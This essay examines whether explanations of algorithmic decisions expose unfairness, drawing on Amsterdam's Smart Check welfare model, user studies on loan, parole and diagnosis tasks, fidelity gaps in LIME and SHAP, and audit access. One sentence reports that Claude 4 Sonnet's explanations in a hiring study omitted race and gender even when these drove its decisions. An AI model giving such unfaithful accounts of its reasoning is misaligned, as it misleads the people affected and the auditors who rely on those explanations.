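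The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that readable models are usually just as accurate as black boxes, but it is more plausible if "about as accurate" allows a small loss. This weakens Rudin's stronger proposal, which applies only if an interpretable model performs equally well, and so covers fewer cases as black boxes improve. Her weaker proposal would be more useful now, because it would show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model in each case.

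Rudin replies that benchmarks keep the data fixed. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the results and then repairing the data improved it significantly. Benchmarks cannot measure this benefit. But readable models are not the only way to find faults in data. LIME also exposed one when it showed that a classifier relied on the word "Posting". Greater accuracy is worth having only if the label is right, because a model that predicts health costs more accurately does not necessarily find sicker patients.

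### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested how far a readable model could help with fairness. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a system to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit them at home. More than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to find problems in a higher share of the cases it investigated.

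Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because a national algorithm for childcare benefits had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over this in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what followed, based on an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests for them on applicants' data that it could not legally share.

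The city chose an EBM with 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age. It also tried to avoid proxies, so it excluded postcodes. The model gave each application a score and flagged those scoring above 0.56.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in this data. The label "investigation-worthy" was partly a matter of opinion, so it could carry over caseworkers' prejudices. Also, more than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

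The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. In March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone this way was disproportionate.

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on about a year of recent applications, and experts checked the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

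| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city had chosen the second row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. By the measure in the last row, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

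To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those of non-Western applicants and more to those of Western applicants. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and deserving investigation, so that inputs associated with a non-Western nationality would count less against an applicant.

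In tests, the correction nearly equalized the share of wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

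The city announced the system in the public Algorithm Register. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, says that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and identified the right applications better than staff did. It also says that the algorithm shows which data led to each flag. The entry now marks the system as out of use but still lists these advantages.

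The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, as one would expect after training on data where half the cases were suspicious. Raising the threshold could have fixed that, but a low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction. It is also unclear whether the model was more biased than caseworkers would have been on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article says a person also reviewed each application, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, which left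 the city with nothing to compare it with.

The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased.

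### What people could read in Smart Check

Choosing a readable model did help. Because the list of inputs was short and understandable, the Participation Council could object to specific ones, and the city removed age as a result. Journalists could invent an applicant and see how the model would score her. If one of the 15 inputs had been as obvious a proxy as the postcode the lender used, somebody would probably have noticed.

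None of this revealed the bias against non-Dutch applicants. Each input was defensible and nationality was not among them, so the city found the bias only by comparing wrongful flags across groups. That required knowing applicants' nationalities and having experts check the flagged cases.

The reversal was even less visible. The city piloted the reweighted model because it had passed the earlier test. The model's 15 curves were the same in the test and the pilot, so reading them could not have shown that it would wrongly flag more women and Dutch applicants in the pilot.

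## Whether people judge fairness better when shown explanations

Even an accurate explanation helps only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. Researchers have run experiments to test whether explanations make a system seem fairer and, separately, whether they help people tell fair decisions from unfair ones.

Explanations can make a system seem fairer without helping people judge whether it is fair. If a lender's letters explaining its decisions satisfied everyone it rejected, including people it had treated unfairly, its system would seem fairer and the unfairness would be harder to notice. Good explanations should raise people's opinion of fair systems and lower their opinion of unfair ones. When a person makes the final decision, explanations should also lead them to overrule bad recommendations more often than good ones.

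### Whether decisions seem fairer

People seem to accept decisions more readily when they are given reasons. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes earlier research in which people were more likely to judge a decision fair when it came with clear, individual reasons, whether a person or a machine had made it.

The type of explanation may matter less. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles, which the invented lender could use like this:

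| Style | What the lender might tell a rejected applicant in group B |
|---|---|
| Input influence | Your income gave you 2 points and your postcode none |
| Sensitivity | With a favoured postcode, you would have got the loan |
| Case-based | An earlier borrower with your income and a similar address did not repay |
| Demographic | We approve 42% of applicants from group B |

In one online experiment, 325 people in the UK each read 12 cases about fictional people who had been refused a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, or whose bank account a computer had frozen. Each participant saw explanations in a single style or none at all. Participants rated, among other things, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. With few exceptions, the ratings did not differ significantly between styles.

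In another experiment, 65 people read about someone whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each explaining its decision in a different style. This time, people considered case-based explanations less fair than sensitivity explanations, and sometimes less fair than the other styles. A rejected applicant could rarely make such a comparison.

Interviews with 19 people help to explain these reactions. Some objected to any judgement based on how other people had behaved. Several wanted to know what the person could do differently, which a sensitivity explanation can show. One participant complained that a demographic explanation gave "no information you can do anything with". Yet for the invented lender, only the demographic style gives any hint of the gap between the groups.

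Binns and colleagues also found that people who said they understood a decision tended to call it fair, with a correlation of 0.40, though they may not have understood it correctly. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves without using a real model, so the experiments could measure only how fair the decisions seemed.

### Reactions to the use of race

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, used the same four explanation styles with a real model, which they trained on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, with race as an input. They also trained a second version on data adjusted to reduce racial bias, which changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. Each of 160 US crowd workers saw one version and one style, and rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. For two of the six, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's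 prediction.

On average, participants rated the original model as less fair than the adjusted one, and gave lower ratings to predictions that depended on race. These ratings suggest that participants detected the bias, but all of them saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without explanations. The predictions that depended on race were also close calls. The original model's confidence in them was only about 52%, so participants may have rated them lower partly because they seemed doubtful.

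Explanations of individual predictions exposed the race-dependent cases better than explanations of the whole model did. Sensitivity explanations were the most direct, because they showed participants that a defendant would have received a different prediction if he had been "Caucasian".

But this lowered the ratings only among people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants thought it was fair or had no strong view. They learned the same fact from the explanation but did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one.

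### Overruling a biased classifier

Noticing bias helps little if people cannot correct it. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer for each biography, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

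The system was right about eight of the 14 cases. All six mistakes followed stereotypes. It classified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Anyone who always followed it would have scored 57%.

Everyone saw the same recommendations. One group saw no explanation, while the other two saw the words behind each recommendation, highlighted by LIME. Each of these two groups saw highlights from a different classifier, and the researchers had trained both classifiers to agree on these 14 biographies. One classifier used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife".

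| | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. The fairness ratings differed by a whole point, although the recommendations were identical. That difference is reasonable, since the questions were about the system's procedures, and guessing someone's job from the word "wife" is a poor procedure. But no one could have used the ratings to tell which system produced fairer results.

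Gendered highlights made the participants' decisions more equal. Without highlights, they mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers and 21.9% of the male ones. With gendered highlights, they made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. They were more willing to overrule the system when its answer fitted a stereotype, whether or not that answer was correct. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article about the study, Gallaga reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the system with gendered highlights than with job-related ones, but no more accurate when they did so.

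Participants who gave the system the lowest fairness rating overruled 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave it the highest. In the group that saw gendered words, distrustful participants overruled more wrong recommendations but also more correct ones, in about the same proportion. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore distinguish between reducing a gap in error rates by recognising errors and reducing it by moving errors from one group to another. Both count as progress under the equal-error-rates standard, but only recognising errors makes the decisions better overall.

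### When the bias comes through a proxy

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a feature's connection to gender is less obvious than that of the word "wife". They took real loan records, added an invented gender and college for each borrower, and trained models that were deliberately biased against women. Some of the 350 participants saw applicants' gender, which their model used directly. Others saw applicants' colleges instead, and their model counted women's colleges against applicants.

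Each participant judged whether ten applicants would repay on time, after seeing the model's prediction for each one. The model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time. Some participants also saw a bar chart showing how much each input had counted for or against the applicant.

Before judging ten more applicants, all participants learned that the model had favoured men and had failed the four-fifths rule. Some people in the college group also saw how strongly each college was associated with women. The table first shows the effect of the charts alone. It then shows the effect of telling people who had the charts about the bias and, in the college group, about the link between colleges and gender.

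| | Model used gender | Model used college |
|---|---|---|
| Charts: did people notice unfairness more? | Yes | No |
| Charts: were their decisions more equal? | No, less equal | No, less equal |
| Charts, then disclosure: did people notice more? | No further change | Yes |
| Charts, then disclosure: were decisions more equal? | No significant change | Yes |

The charts made participants less likely to approve women, even when they could see that the model was using gender. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions. Some participants who saw the charts began to judge the colleges in line with those predictions. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Another had learned about the bias but not about the individual colleges. This participant thought that Bryn Mawr might be a women's college but did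 not know how to recognise discrimination from the chart.

Disclosure helped mainly by undoing the harm the charts had caused. People who had both the charts and the disclosure were better at recognising unfairness than people who had neither, but their decisions were no more equal. Disclosing the bias and the link to gender without charts also made people more aware of the college model's unfairness, but did not make approval rates for men and women significantly more equal.

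Some of the improvement after disclosure may have come from participants approving more women to reach a target, rather than from better judgement. The researchers had told them that approval rates for women should be at least 80% of those for men. On average, participants still made more equal decisions than the model alone in every version of the experiment.

The harm may also continue after people stop seeing explanations. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they stopped receiving the model's predictions.

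### Clinicians and biased diagnoses

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether professionals do better in their own field. They studied 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

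The clinicians diagnosed two patients without help and six with an AI model. For three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. One such model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased model, the heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs that showed signs of age, such as low bone density.

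| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy clinicians lost when using the biased models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval was −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI. Jabbour told the magazine The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults in the heatmaps obvious and was surprised that the heatmaps did not help.

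This experiment measured whether diagnoses were correct rather than whether errors fell equally on old and young patients. It is still relevant to fairness, because clinicians who cannot see that a model is basing pneumonia diagnoses on old age cannot protect older patients from it. Heatmaps may also add little when a model is unbiased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI. Adding a heatmap raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant.

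### Showing the bias itself

A designer could show people a model's bias directly, rather than showing them which inputs it used and hoping they spot the bias. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 people in the United States who had no special training, half Black and half white. Participants decided whether to grant parole to invented prisoners in three conditions: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The chart showed how strongly the AI favoured one group and how much each input contributed to that bias. The researchers generated the charts at random, so the charts gave no clue to which recommendations were wrong.

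Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, but the researchers report that the charts made decisions fairer. For each participant, they calculated the gap between the shares of Black and white prisoners refused parole, regardless of which group was refused more often. The average gap was much smaller with the charts.

The number of decisions can explain this result. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts. Someone who tossed a coin for four Black and four white prisoners would often refuse three from one group and one from the other, a gap of 50 points, without any bias. With 16 in each group, luck would mostly even out. The last column shows the average gap that coin tosses would produce:

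| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported racial gap in refusals | Gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| AI recommendations | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| Recommendations and charts | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues say they simulated this problem in advance and found no significant effect. But the reported gaps are so close to the gaps coin tosses would produce that they are not good evidence that the charts reduced bias.

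After watching a short introductory video, participants in the study correctly identified the amount of bias from such charts 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They also found the system harder to use with the charts than without them.

### Looking for a named attribute

In the experiments by Dodge, Schoeffer and Goyal and their colleagues, people became suspicious when an explanation mentioned race or gender, or used words that clearly referred to it. Mentioning a women's college did not have this effect until the researchers explained its connection to gender. The clinicians' heatmaps did not name an attribute either, so to detect the bias, a clinician had to recognise that the bright areas showed bone density, connect this with age, and conclude that the model was using age in place of signs of disease.

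The attributes named in an explanation are a poor guide to outcomes, because a model can give group membership no weight and still produce a large gap between groups. The invented lender's explanations mention only income and postcode, so most people would probably find little to object to. If the lender closed the gap by approving extra applicants because they belonged to group B, an honest explanation would have to mention group membership, and people would probably trust the system less.

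These reactions can change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people became more willing to accept the use of sensitive information after learning that it made error rates more equal or that leaving it out could harm marginalised groups. An explanation of a single decision does not contain this kind of evidence about outcomes. Participants in most of these experiments also judged cases one at a time, although a difference in approval rates is visible only across many cases.

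None of these experiments tested written explanations from language models. The same problem may well arise with them, because Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations in the hiring study never mentioned race or gender, even when these had changed its decision.

### People with a stake and trained auditors

Most participants were members of the public judging imaginary decisions about strangers. Someone who has been denied a loan may read the explanation more carefully, or may reject any explanation because of the result. They may also know things about their own case that a stranger does not, and they can appeal. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no such personal stake, so their findings may not predict how affected people would react.

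The experiments provide even less evidence about trained auditors. The clinicians were experts in medicine but not necessarily in reading heatmaps, and they took part through an online survey rather than at work. An auditor could compare hundreds of decisions, run the model again with different inputs, and look up which inputs are associated with a protected attribute. The loan experiment gives some reason to think this would help, because participants recognised the bias against women's colleges once they had information about the colleges and gender. But the researchers had also told them the model was biased, which an auditor would have to discover.

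## Whether the explanation itself is reliable and equal for all groups

A wrong explanation will mislead even a trained auditor who relies on it. Some explanation methods unintentionally describe a model well for one group of people and poorly for another. The company that supplies an explanation may also prefer one that makes its decisions look good.

### Fidelity gaps

A surrogate is a simple model that people can read in place of the black box it imitates. One measure of a surrogate's fidelity is the share of people for whom it gives the same decision as the black box. A fidelity gap is a difference in fidelity between groups.

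Suppose a lender's black box evaluates 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. A surrogate gives the same decision as the black box for 95 people in group A and 80 in group B. Its overall fidelity is 87.5%, with a gap of 15 percentage points between the groups. If only a tenth of the applicants belonged to group B, overall fidelity would be 93.5%, and a developer who looked only at that number would miss the gap.

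The surrogate's mistakes might look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Black box approves | 60 | 42 |
| Black box rejects, surrogate approves | 2 | 18 |
| Black box approves, surrogate rejects | 3 | 2 |
| Surrogate approves | 59 | 58 |

Anyone who read the surrogate would conclude that the lender approves both groups at almost the same rate, when the real gap is 18 points. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove the general rule:

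surrogate's gap − black box's gap = average error in group A − average error in group B

An error counts as +1 if the surrogate wrongly approves someone and −1 if it wrongly rejects them. In the example, both sides equal −0.17.

A fidelity gap doesn't always hide a disparity, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the 20 mistakes in group B had been ten wrongful approvals and ten wrongful rejections, the surrogate would have approved 42 people in that group and shown nearly the whole gap in approval rates. But it would still have given one in five people in group B a false account of their decision, compared with one in 20 in group A. Group B would therefore have received most of the misleading explanations that Rudin warns about.

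### How large the gaps are

Balagopalan and colleagues looked for fidelity gaps in four sets of records. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each, then explained both with LIME, SHAP, an additive model and a small decision tree. The table gives some of the average gaps between groups, in percentage points:

| What the black box predicts | Groups | LIME, logistic regression | LIME, neural network | Additive model, neural network | Decision tree, neural network |
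|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 1.5 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

Most of the gaps were small, and the largest came from using LIME on a neural network. SHAP had no gap when its explanations included every input, because its attributions add up to the model's output, but gaps appeared when the explanations left some inputs out. A lender would have to leave some out too, since few applicants would read a letter with 30 reasons.

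The majority group sometimes had the worse explanations. In the income data, LIME's fidelity for the group with worse explanations was 6.9 points below the overall average, and the gap between the two groups was 20.6 points. These figures imply that this group makes up about two thirds of the people, which in this dataset means men. A likely reason is that few of the women had high incomes, so a simple model could match most predictions about them by always predicting a low income.

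The researchers tried several remedies, with mixed results. One trains LIME's simple model twice, giving extra weight the second time to cases it got wrong the first time. With neural networks, this narrowed the gaps in three of the four datasets but made no difference in the fourth, on reoffending. Another trains the decision tree on equal numbers of people from each group. This did not reliably help, and in one case it widened the gap.

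They also made the black box itself fairer. In the bar exam data, this reduced the decision tree's gap from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the gap rose from 5.8 points to 7.0 on a different measure of fidelity, based on whether the surrogate ranks people in the same order as the black box. Bringing the black box close to demographic parity also made it predict that more than 99% of students would pass, which left little to explain.

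Balagopalan and colleagues estimated the harm by simulating an admissions officer who uses the bar exam predictions and their explanations. They calculated that unequal explanations could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. The number is only illustrative, because they based the officer's behaviour on studies of a different task. The harm would be smaller if officers mostly ignored the explanations.

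### Other ways an explanation can be worse

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, imagine a diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant details such as the hospital's name. The explanations reveal this for male patients, so doctors use their own judgement. For female patients, the explanations wrongly list relevant inputs such as fever instead, so doctors trust the model and make more mistakes.

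They tested six attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on data about German borrowers, school students and the defendants in the COMPAS dataset. For each dataset, they explained a logistic regression and a neural network, and compared four qualities of the explanations between men and women or between racial groups:

| Quality | Question | Comparisons with a significant gap | Where the fault may lie |
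|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Does the explanation pick out the inputs that matter most to the model? | 13 of 54 | The explanation method |
| Consistency | Does running the method again give the same explanation? | 1 of 36 | The explanation method |
| Stability | Do similar people get similar explanations? | 5 of 36 | The method or the model |
| Sparsity | How few inputs does the explanation use? | 11 of 36 | The method or the model |

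Thirty of the 162 comparisons showed a significant gap, whereas chance alone would produce about eight. The study did not test any remedies.

SHAP had more fidelity gaps than any other method in Dai and colleagues' study, but it had none in Balagopalan and colleagues' study when it used every input. The two studies define fidelity differently. Balagopalan and colleagues checked whether an explanation reproduces the model's output. Dai and colleagues mainly added small random changes to every input except the five that the explanation ranked highest, and recorded how far the prediction moved. Attributions can add up exactly to the model's output and still rank the wrong inputs first. A company could therefore truthfully report no fidelity gap under one definition while having a significant gap under the other.

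### Explanations written by language models

Companies increasingly use language models to turn attribution scores into readable letters, which adds another step at which groups can be treated differently. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested this step by itself. They took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. Five language models then each wrote an explanation for every person, using that person's details and three largest SHAP values.

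The researchers repeated this with the person's protected attribute included, left out, or swapped for another group's. They found significant disparities in every dataset and model, and traced them to two causes. Certain details that were more common in some groups than in others led the models to make plausible but false statements. Mentioning the protected attribute also led the models to explain less, or to write more negatively, for groups that have historically faced discrimination or that people associate with worse outcomes.

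A more accurate language model removed the disparities in false statements, and leaving out the protected attribute removed most of the other disparities. A lender would need to do both and also test the letters separately, because they could still be unequal even if the credit model were fair and its SHAP values accurate.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) reports disparities on all eight of its measures when only a person's group changed, but this is much weaker evidence. The main test checked whether the size of the differences, regardless of direction, was typically above zero. Almost any variation in wording would pass that test, even variation between two names from the same group.

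### Equal outcomes, different reasoning

Explanations can also differ between groups because the model itself weighs the same information differently for each group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that a model can meet every standard test of outcomes and still be unfair in this way. They imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other.

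Their definition of a fair explanation requires, for every x,

P(E | X = x, G = A) = P(E | X = x, G = B)

Here, E is the explanation, G is the person's group, and X contains the inputs relevant to the task, excluding the protected attribute and its proxies. People with the same relevant inputs should get the same range of explanations, whatever their group.

The result depends on which inputs count as relevant. If only income is relevant, the invented lender fails, because postcode counts in favour of 60% of high-income applicants in group A and 42% of those in group B. If postcode is relevant too, the lender passes. Applying the definition cannot show whether postcode is fair to use, because somebody has to decide that first.

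It is also doubtful whether using different reasoning for each group is a separate wrong. Suppose another lender gives people in group A 3 points for a high income and 2 for low debts, but gives people in group B 2 points for a high income and 3 for low debts. Each group has 25 people with both advantages, 25 with only a high income, 25 with only low debts and 25 with neither.

With a pass mark of 3, the lender approves 50 people from each group and meets demographic parity. But it approves someone with only a high income if she is in group A and rejects her if she is in group B. This is ordinary disparate treatment, and a flip test would detect it. The difference in reasoning matters here because it changes who gets a loan.

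With a pass mark of 5, the lender approves only the 25 people in each group who have both advantages, and changing someone's group never changes the decision. Applicants could still object to being judged by a different standard because of their group, and the lender would start treating them differently if it lowered the pass mark. The formula is therefore worth correcting, although nobody has yet lost a loan because of it. In both cases, different reasoning is mainly a sign that disparate treatment is present or likely to follow.

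Giving a group worse explanations is more plausibly a wrong in itself. If people are entitled to an explanation so that they can correct mistakes and plan their lives, a group that more often gets a false one receives less of what it is owed, even if every decision is right. Popoola and Sheppard's definition covers both problems, but the two need different remedies. Dai and colleagues point out that if a model really does use more inputs for one group, forcing that group's explanations to be as short as everyone else's could make them less accurate.

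### When the explainer has something to gain

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes situations where people share a goal from ones where their interests conflict. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want explanations that expose its mistakes. A bank that has refused a loan does not have this incentive, because the customer might use the explanation to challenge the decision.

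The bank can also choose among many explanations. For a common type of black box trained on German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Different attribution methods also gave very different accounts of the same prediction. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason against which to check these accounts. A bank can even give a harmless-looking explanation for a discriminatory model.

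They conclude that post-hoc explanations of individual decisions are "either trivial or harmful" when interests conflict. To check whether a company's explanations match its model, an examiner must be able to run the model on cases of her choice. Once she can do that, she can test the decisions for discrimination directly and ignore the explanations. They add that if society is unwilling to leave companies any discretion, it will have to forbid black boxes and require models that people can read.

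This is convincing advice for an examiner, but a rejected applicant usually cannot run the model. A truthful statement that a higher income would have led to approval is still useful to her, even if the bank chose it from a hundred others. Since the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, a company that owes an explanation under EU law must give a true one, but it can still choose which true explanation to give.

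The argument also does not count against explanation methods that the examiner runs herself. She may need them, for instance, to tell the invented lender from the income-only lender. Bordt and colleagues accept that her tests may resemble explanation methods, but what matters to them is that she designs and runs the tests.

### What makes an audit trustworthy

An auditor should therefore choose the explanation method and the comparison population herself, preferably before she sees any results. She also needs a complete record of every decision and each person's group, from a source the company cannot edit. US lenders generally may not ask about group membership, but without it she cannot calculate an impact ratio or a fidelity gap.

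How much she can learn also depends on her access to the model:

| Access | What she could learn about the invented lender |
|---|---|
| Running the model on chosen cases | A different postcode changes the decision, and a different income does not |
| Seeing inside the model | Income earns 2 points, postcode 3 and group none |
| Training data and internal documents | Why the lender chose postcode, and whether it had evidence that postcode predicts repayment |

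*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least the access in the top row, because it provides concrete evidence about the system they are auditing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue that auditors need more than this, because access to a model's internals allows stronger tests and documents help auditors decide what to test. For example, the researchers who found the fault in the health-care algorithm had to know that it predicted costs. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had and which methods they used, since finding no problems is weaker evidence if the auditor could only run a few cases.

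Finally, the auditor should compare the explanations with the outcomes. The surrogate that approved 59 people in group A and 58 in group B would fail this check, because the black box approved 60 and 42. If an attribution method traces a gap to postcode, giving applicants random postcodes should close the gap. If the tests disagree, at least one account is incomplete or wrong. Even if they agree, the decisions may still be unfair.

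Popoola and Sheppard recommend a similar order. Their audit starts with outcomes, then compares explanations and recourse between groups. Finally, auditors ask people from the affected groups whether they can identify the main reason for a decision and know how to contest it. Popoola and Sheppard warn that an audit relying only on post-hoc explanations cannot certify a model's reasoning as fair, even if the audit finds nothing wrong.

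### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies object that this kind of access would expose their trade secrets. Those that have spent heavily on a model have reason to fear that a competitor will copy it. Post-hoc explanations are attractive partly because, as Bordt and colleagues note, a company can provide them without disclosing the model.

Privacy is a separate objection, because an audit may need incomes, medical histories or ethnic origins that people never agreed to share with an auditor. EU law also restricts who may see sensitive data that a company uses to look for bias.

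Both objections apply much more strongly to publishing the material than to letting an auditor inspect it in confidence. The pymetrics researchers, for example, could publish their findings without revealing the company's confidential details. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a regulator or court already decides when a company and an affected person disagree about trade secrets.

A company could also protect people's data by running the auditor's tests itself, as Amsterdam did for the journalists, but the auditor would have to trust the company to use the right model and include every record. A regulator could reduce that risk by running the tests on its own computers, with a copy of the model and the records.
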